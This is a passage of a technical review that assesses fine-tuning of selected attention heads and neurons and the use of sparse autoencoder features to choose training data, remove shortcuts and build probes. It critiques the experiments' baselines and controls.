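The gains nearly disappear on COMET, which uses a neural network to rate translation quality. Fine-tuning only the selected neurons scored 77.7 on science and 79.4 on microblogs, both only 0.3 points above the untrained model, and full fine-tuning scored higher on science. BLEU scores are higher when a translation uses the same words as the reference, so some of the improvement in BLEU may come from learning the style of the reference translations.

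### One multiplier per attention head

Another approach is to select heads through training. *LoFiT* (2024), by Yin, Ye and Durrett, first learns scaling factors for the outputs of every head and selects the 3% to 10% of heads with the largest factors. It then discards the scaling factors and learns a fixed vector to add to each selected head's output, which takes about 12,000 parameters for Llama 2 7B.

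On in-domain tests covering three models and three tasks on truthfulness and reasoning, training the chosen heads gave an average score of 73.4, compared with 69.4 for random heads. Training heads chosen for a different task could be worse than training random ones. Yin and colleagues also trained a chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and tested it on three other question-answering datasets. It averaged 60.5, compared with 60.0 before training and 58.8 with LoRA. This is evidence of good retention, but they didn't repeat the test with random heads, so the reason may be the small number of trained parameters rather than the choice of heads.

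Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, use an even simpler method. They learn a single number $\beta_{l,h}$ for each head and change nothing else, so the update to the residual stream becomes

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} (1+\beta_{l,h})\,a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Every $\beta_{l,h}$ starts at zero, which leaves the model unchanged. A value of −1 switches a head off and a value of 1 doubles its output. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, so training changes 512 numbers. A penalty on large values discourages unnecessary changes. After training, the team can merge the multipliers into the model's weights, so running the model takes no extra computation.

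Oikarinen and colleagues tested four models on six classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and phishing links. They trained every method on prompts containing ten labelled examples, which raised accuracy by about ten points over training on one example at a time. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that varies the rank between weight matrices, and IA3 learns to rescale the model's internal activations.

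| Labelled examples | Head multipliers | LoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| 30 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| 50 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.3 |

With ten examples, the multipliers beat the best alternative by almost four points. The methods performed about equally with 100 examples, and the alternatives did better from around 300. The multipliers' advantage with ten examples came mostly from recognising phishing links, toxic comments and attempts to get round a model's safety training. On news topics, LoRA did better with ten examples.

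The researchers averaged the results over ten random choices of training examples and chose all the settings by cross-validation within those few examples. Most studies of fine-tuning use a separate labelled set to choose settings, so these results are more relevant to a team with very little data.

They tested retention but not transfer between domains. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to recognise phishing links, then tested it on film reviews, news topics and emotions. Training with the other methods on ten examples reduced accuracy on these tasks, while training the multipliers on 30 slightly increased it.

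This may be because training increased the multipliers of the same two heads on all four of these tasks. When the researchers doubled the output of those two heads, average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.7%, and when they switched the heads off, it fell to 66.8%. The heads seem to help the model use the examples in its prompt, whatever the task. If so, multipliers learned on book reviews might also help with airline reviews, but the researchers measured the effect on the same tasks they had used to find the heads.

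The experiments also don't show that attention heads are the right units to scale. With ten examples, any method that trains only 512 numbers might overfit less than LoRA, which trains about 106,000 in the same model. A fair control would train 512 multipliers on randomly chosen groups of neurons.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Some neurons in multilingual models are active mainly on text in one language. If these neurons limit what the model can do in Hindi or Urdu, training them might help it transfer a skill it has learned in English to those languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* and found no benefit.

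To find the neurons, they measured how often each one was active on Wikipedia text in each language. They then divided these rates by their total, so that they add up to 1, and calculated the entropy

$$-\sum_{l} P_l \log P_l$$

where $P_l$ is the neuron's share for language $l$. A neuron active only on Hindi has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on every language has the highest possible entropy. The neurons with low entropy count as language-specific.

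The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English inference problems, using LoRA with a mask that limited changes in the feed-forward layers to the chosen neurons. They then tested it in other languages. They used no labelled examples from those languages, but they did use Wikipedia text in them to find the neurons, so this is unsupervised adaptation.

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
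| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |

Training random neurons gave similar results. Overwriting the language-specific neurons' activations with typical values for the target language, without training them, didn't help consistently either, and sometimes made performance much worse. Mondal and colleagues suggest that these neurons also carry information the task needs, so changing them to suit the language disrupts the task.

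The training result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In every version, the researchers also trained the attention layers and the output layer, and those layers may have learned everything that could be learned from the English data. The experiment shows that training these neurons adds nothing to ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how well training only these neurons would work.

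As one of their comparisons, Jiang and colleagues used the same entropy method to find domain-specific neurons. On the Koran, training those neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave a BLEU score of 18.1, lower than training random neurons or not training at all. On the two unseen Chinese domains, training them worked better than training random neurons but worse than LoRA.

### What it costs to find the components

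Most of these methods have to search for the parameters before they can train them.

| Method | Search before the final training | Parameters trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical fine-tuning | One training run for each block | One block |
| Sentiment circuit | Score and prune heads using 150 source examples and a validation set | 29 million of 1.2 billion |
| Translation neurons | Score neurons on 10,000 translated examples | 146 million of 8 billion |
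| LoFiT | One extra training run | 12,000 of 7 billion |
| Head multipliers | None | 512 of 1.2 billion |

To avoid the repeated runs, Lee and colleagues tried a single run that gave higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. This method averaged 80.7% over seven datasets, compared with 79.8% for full fine-tuning and 82.7% for fine-tuning only the best block, so it achieved about a third of the best block's gain over full fine-tuning.

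Finding the sentiment circuit can take more computation than the training it is meant to make more efficient. For each head they consider pruning, the researchers measure how well the circuit works alone and how much the model loses without it. Suppose each measurement uses the 100 Indonesian validation examples. Checking just the 63 heads that survive then takes 63 × 2 × 100 = 12,600 forward passes. Training on 100 examples for five rounds takes 500 training passes, each requiring about as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 1,500 forward passes. The search therefore takes at least eight times as much computation as training on one language, although one search serves all four languages. Nur'aini and colleagues also report that the search needs more memory than standard fine-tuning.

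Scoring the translation neurons takes a forward and a backward pass for each of the 10,000 examples, roughly the same computation as one epoch of LoRA training on them. The final training uses only 2,000 examples. The method therefore uses less computation than LoRA only if training runs for more than one epoch. It doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because scoring requires reference translations for all 10,000 examples.

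Training only a few parameters doesn't necessarily save memory. Both Jiang and colleagues and Nur'aini and colleagues calculate the gradient for whole weight matrices and then set most of it to zero. Unless the software stores only the selected entries, the gradients and Adam's running averages use as much memory as training every entry in those matrices. LoRA avoids this because its trainable matrices are small.

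Choosing parameters by a fixed rule avoids the search. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) supports training only the value matrix, which determines what information a head copies, with a theoretical analysis of simplified attention layers. In a synthetic test, this preserved the model's ability to learn a different task from examples in its prompt better than training every parameter did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TAIA that trains the whole model and then keeps only the changes to its attention layers. TAIA therefore uses as much memory as full fine-tuning.

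In the experiments on Indonesian languages, fine-tuning randomly chosen heads, which requires no search, improved transfer nearly as much as fine-tuning the circuit. A team can therefore train a random set of heads first and run circuit discovery only if the model loses other abilities it needs.

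## Can internal features choose training data or correct a model's representations?

Training heads and neurons chosen for their role in a task often worked little better than training random ones. Heads and neurons may be the wrong units, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and changing it affects all of them. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal vectors into narrower features. Researchers have used these features to choose training examples, to change how a model represents noisy text and to remove shortcuts.

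### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy another model's internal vectors using only a few features at a time. Suresh and colleagues use the standard form. For a residual stream vector $x$,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the copy $\hat{x}$. In the SAE used for Llama 3.1 8B, $x$ has 4,096 numbers and $z$ has 65,536, nearly all of them zero for any one token. At the word "delayed" in an airline review, for example, the active features might include one for air travel and one for complaints.

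Training minimises

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

An SAE has more features than $x$ has dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Training an SAE needs no labels, but the loss doesn't force the features to match the concepts the model uses, or any that a person would recognise.

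Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. A team can skip this training if someone has already published an SAE for its model, as someone had for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The energy score

If an SAE has learned the usual patterns in a model's vectors, an unfamiliar text should be harder to reconstruct, or should activate features that rarely occur together with ordinary text. Suresh and colleagues combine both signs in what they call an energy score:

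$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. The table shows how much a feature with an activation of 2 adds to the score.

| How often the feature is active in training | Log term | Added to the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
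| 1 time in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The researchers say that dividing by $s$ puts the two parts on a similar scale. But by their formula, the reconstruction error part is about 1 for a typical token, while the average score on clean text was 528. Unless they scaled the parts in some other way, nearly all of the score comes from the active features.

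The energy score separates clean stories from stories with typos fairly well. With typos in 20% of words, a classifier using only the energy score had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for the entropy of the model's predictions. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average training vector, relative to the spread of the training vectors. With typos in 80% of words, the AUC was 0.999 for the energy score and 0.98 for Mahalanobis distance.

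### How much typos hurt

Putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 of the 25-million-parameter model that had never seen a typo. To see whether typos also reduce accuracy in ordinary models, Suresh and colleagues added them to the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with characters from nearby keys or changed capitalisation, and left numbers unchanged.

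| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |

GPT-5-thinking-nano lost the fewest points, but its error rate still rose by about half, from 8.7% to 13.5%, roughly the same proportional increase as Llama's. It made these extra mistakes even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typo.

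Part of the loss may come from memorisation, because a typo could stop a model from recognising a question it saw in training. The researchers repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU built to avoid contamination. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini lost 13.3 points on MMLU but only 5.8 on MMLU-CF. Llama lost 7.4 points on MMLU-CF at that rate, less than half its loss on MMLU with typos in just 5% of words. Both models still lost points on MMLU-CF, so memorisation isn't the whole explanation, but the MMLU figures probably exaggerate how badly typos affect a model's understanding.

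### Choosing training text by its energy

A team that wants its model to cope with typos could train it on the texts the model finds most unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues tested this on the 25-million-parameter model:

1. Add typos to a set of stories and calculate each text's average energy score.
2. Sort the texts by score and divide them into ten equal groups.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group, leaving the typos themselves out of the loss so that the model learns to read them but not to write them.
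4. Test every copy on the same held-out stories with typos.

With scores from layer 6, copies trained on texts above the 70th percentile had a final loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. They matched that copy's loss in about two-thirds as many training steps.

The researchers compared the energy score with two other ways of sorting the texts. The table gives the final loss when 80% of words have typos, as a percentage of the loss for the lowest tenth under the same method.

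| Group used for training | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest tenth | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seventh | 99.7 | 98.1 | 96.8 |
| Highest tenth | 99.9 | 98.4 | 97.1 |

They conclude that the energy score selects better training data. The percentages don't quite establish this, because each column is measured relative to its own starting point. If the lowest tenth by entropy was already good training data, every group in that column could have a low loss and still show a figure near 100.

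There is also no comparison with randomly chosen texts, which a team would use without an SAE. The ten groups sorted by energy average 97.8, about 1% above the best group. If a random sample does about as well as the average group, the advantage of using the energy score is closer to 1% than 3%. High-energy texts may also contain more typos, in which case counting misspelt words would find them without an SAE.

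The advantage was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment on a realistic model, Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA. The gains were, in their words, "fairly minimal", probably because Llama had already seen many typos in pretraining. In the small model, they found a similar pattern for changes of style. Training on higher-energy passages helped more for Shakespeare (average energy 600) and, less reliably, for modern poetry (558). All these experiments trained on text from the target domain, so this is adaptation without labels.

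### Choosing varied data

Other researchers use SAE features to make a training set more varied. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 conversations from a pool of 939,000. In simplified form, their method gives a set of examples $I$ the value

$$F(I) = \sum_f \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in I} \omega_i z_{if}\Big)$$

where $z_{if}$ is the activation of feature $f$ on example $i$, $\omega_i$ is a quality score and $\phi$ is a function with diminishing returns. If $\phi$ is a square root, the first example of a concept adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32. The method therefore prefers good examples of concepts that the set doesn't yet cover.

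This study did compare its chosen conversations with a random selection of the same size. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, the chosen conversations gave better average results than either the random ones or all 939,000. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they also beat the selection made by MIG, an earlier method, by about one point, and took roughly a fifth of the time to select. The features aren't the only reason for these gains, since the method also used the quality score and limits on length. The SAE analysed vectors from a separate embedding model, so the features describe the texts rather than what the trained model finds difficult.

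*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own features to select, order and batch problems for reinforcement learning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, this raised average accuracy by 3.1% and reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer steps. Both studies suggest that SAE features can make training more efficient, but neither tested whether choosing data this way helps on a domain left out of training.

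### Pulling noisy transcripts towards clean text

Features can also serve as a training target. Suresh and colleagues used Spoken-SQuAD, in which the passages are speech-recognition transcripts of the original SQuAD passages and contain misheard words and broken grammar. They trained LoRA adapters in the layers before layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to reduce

$$\lVert z(x) - \bar{z} \rVert_2^2$$

where $z(x)$ contains the layer-19 features of a transcript and $\bar{z}$ is their average over clean passages. The loss doesn't use the answers to the questions, so the method needs 5,000 pairs of noisy and clean passages but no labels. (The researchers used the same method to make Llama refuse more prompts designed to get round its safety training.)

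They then measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Passages | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 49.45 | 58.33 | 8.88 |
| Clean text | 59.97 | 67.88 | 7.91 |
| Gap | 10.52 | 9.55 | |

The researchers say the new transcript score nearly closes the gap with clean text, but they are comparing the adapted model on transcripts with the original model on clean text. The adapted model also improved by almost eight points on clean text, so the gap between the two kinds of passage shrank by only about one point. With 5,351 test questions, a change that small could be chance.

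The adapters seem to have made the model better at the whole task, since a method that corrected only the effect of noise should have left the clean score roughly unchanged. They may have made the model's answers shorter, which would raise the score because exact match counts an otherwise correct answer as wrong if it contains extra words.

The appendix has no plain LoRA baseline for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the SAE helped. If ordinary LoRA training on the same passages also gained nine points, a team could skip the SAE. A closer control would train the same adapters to match the average of the original 4,096-number vectors instead of the average features. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from moving the transcripts' vectors towards those of clean text, and splitting the vectors into features would be unnecessary.

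### Removing a shortcut by hand

The uses so far treat features as numbers and don't require anyone to understand them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had people read the features and remove those that looked like shortcuts. They call the method SHIFT:

1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were zero. Keep the features with the largest effects.
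2. Look at the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that seem irrelevant.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data without them.

The experiment used short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could tell the professions apart perfectly by gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. No objective such as group DRO could reveal the classifier's reliance on gender during training, because no training example distinguished classifying by gender from classifying by profession.

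The classifier used vectors from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers found 67 features that affected its answers and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which should be 50% if the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the lowest of the four accuracies for male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

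| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels from such data. It also worked much better than removing neurons, even when the researchers used balanced labels to choose the neurons. They abandoned a version in which people judged neurons, because hardly any were interpretable.

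This is the clearest case in which understanding a model's parts improved its results on a new distribution, but the problem was unusually easy because gender is a recognisable shortcut and the researchers had built it into the data themselves, so they knew what they might find. A blind test, with judges who hadn't seen how the data were made, would better show whether the method can uncover unknown shortcuts. Features would also be harder to judge when the shortcut resembles the task, as with formal language in legitimate emails.

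*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on three language models. Its method, CircuitLasso, finds the features by training a sparse linear classifier on them. It reached about the same accuracy as SHIFT with fewer features and much less computation.

### Why features did worse than simple probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn shortcuts than one that uses the whole vector. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) supports part of this idea with a theorem. A rule that depends on few features will generalise if the training and test distributions overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the rule uses, however the distributions differ on the other features.

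*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary logistic regression on the model's original internal vectors. The comparison covered 113 classification tasks. Eight of them also had shifted tests, made for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better on the shifted tests. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when there was little training data, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

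One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature was never active on the French phrase. The concept and the feature always appeared together in the English training data, but the French data contained the concept without the feature, so the overlap that the theorem requires was missing.

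The researchers also asked a language model to rank features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than it had fallen under the shift. Performance therefore fell mainly because even the relevant features didn't transfer. SHIFT could have the same weakness, since removing a gender feature that responds only to English might leave the model still using gender as a shortcut in French.

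Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on requests from other datasets that were disguised in new ways. A linear probe on the original vectors had an AUC of 1.0 in-domain and 0.999 on the new data. A probe using about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect in-domain but distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

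Some of the loss came from the reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's copies of the vectors instead of the originals, its score fell by only 0.002 in-domain but by 0.048 on the new data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the new data. They also suggest that an SAE may represent shortcuts just as well as the real signal, so a probe that uses few features may still use the wrong ones.

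The features did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the best features for detecting harmful requests responded to question marks, which distinguished the two classes because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other shortcuts before training any probe, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults by checking which texts logistic regression scored highest.

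*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), a smaller study, found more variation. It tested whether a model's vectors show that a question is answerable. The best features reached about 80% accuracy in-domain, and linear probes reached about 90%. A few features matched the linear probe on one of the new datasets, but both the features and the probe did badly on another. Good features may therefore exist, but a team without labels from the target domain has no obvious way to identify them.

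These experiments all use classifiers that read a fixed model, so they don't test fine-tuning directly. But they do show why the missing LoRA baseline matters. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by researchers from the 113-task study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

### Whether better autoencoders would help

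Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, argue that SAE training is partly at fault. The penalty on activations rewards merging a general feature into a narrower one that often occurs with it. For example, a feature for words starting with S may end up responding only to short words starting with S. They replaced 30% of the input tokens with "..." during training to break up such pairings. This raised average performance on the eight shifted tasks by 1.5% for one small model and 2.4% for another, but linear probes on the original vectors still did better.

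Korznikov and colleagues question whether SAE features are meaningful at all. They built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and tested four kinds of SAE on them. Three kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, even though the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors. The SAEs found mainly the most common features.

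They also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts of each SAE random or close to their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and changing a model's answers by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts.

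This criticism matters less for the energy score, which doesn't need each feature to mean something. Suresh and colleagues repeated their small-model experiments with SAEs trained from three other random starting points and got nearly the same results, although such SAEs usually learn different features. But the score gives most weight to rare features, which SAEs recovered worst in the artificial test. A useful experiment would test whether an SAE with random directions selects equally good training data.

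*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) extends the criticism to linear probes, which can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. It proposes sparse coding, which searches for the best few features for each input instead of calculating them in one step. In a small artificial example, sparse coding recovered the concepts in a combination left out of training, while SAEs did not. The search takes more computation for each input.

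Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs may be a poor tool for acting on known concepts but a powerful one for discovering unknown ones. This could reconcile the positive and negative results, since detecting harmful requests involves acting on a known concept, while finding the question-mark shortcut involves discovering an unknown one. SAEs would then be most useful before fine-tuning, for checking the training data.

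### Keeping a shortcut out without finding it

A method from June 2026 controls what a model learns without locating any features. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use two LoRA adapters:

1. Train the first adapter on data that shows only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Freeze it and leave it attached while training the second adapter on the main data, which shows both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
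3. Remove the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

During the second step, the model already produces the unwanted behaviour, so the second adapter has less reason to learn it.

The two shopping sites show how this could work for a shortcut. Exclamation marks gave the right label for 80% of the reviews and words of praise for 75%. Suppose the first adapter already gives exclamation marks the right weight, and the two adapters' effects on the log-odds add up. The second adapter then has to learn only the effect of praise. After the first is removed, the classifier gives a review with words of praise a 75% chance of being favourable, with or without an exclamation mark. The invariant classifier gives the same probability, but this method doesn't need training domains in which the shortcut's reliability differs.

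The first adapter has to match the shortcut's strength in the main data. If it treated exclamation marks as 95% reliable when they were less reliable than that in the main data, the second adapter would learn to offset the difference. The classifier would then count an exclamation mark as evidence of a complaint when used without the first adapter.

Riché and colleagues tested three versions on nine combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour, using five families of models. In one test, the main data contained French answers written in a cipher and no ordinary French. All three versions taught the model to answer in French without reliably teaching it the cipher. An older method called inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training to use the cipher, didn't work because the model couldn't follow the instruction.

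The comparison also included concept ablation fine-tuning, which finds the directions in the residual stream that represent the unwanted behaviour and removes them during training. On average, the inoculation adapters offered better trade-offs between learning the wanted behaviour and avoiding the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between tests. The simplest version of the adapters suppressed the unwanted behaviour strongly but also learned less of the wanted behaviour. The versions that adjust the first adapter's strength for each token kept more of both behaviours.

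Inoculation adapters require training one extra adapter but add no computation when the model is in use. A team must already know the unwanted behaviour and have data that shows it separately, whereas SHIFT can in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The nine tests of inoculation adapters involved behaviours such as flattery and harmful advice, not shortcuts in a classifier. Researchers could compare the two methods directly on the biographies of professors and nurses by first training an adapter to recognise gender from other text.
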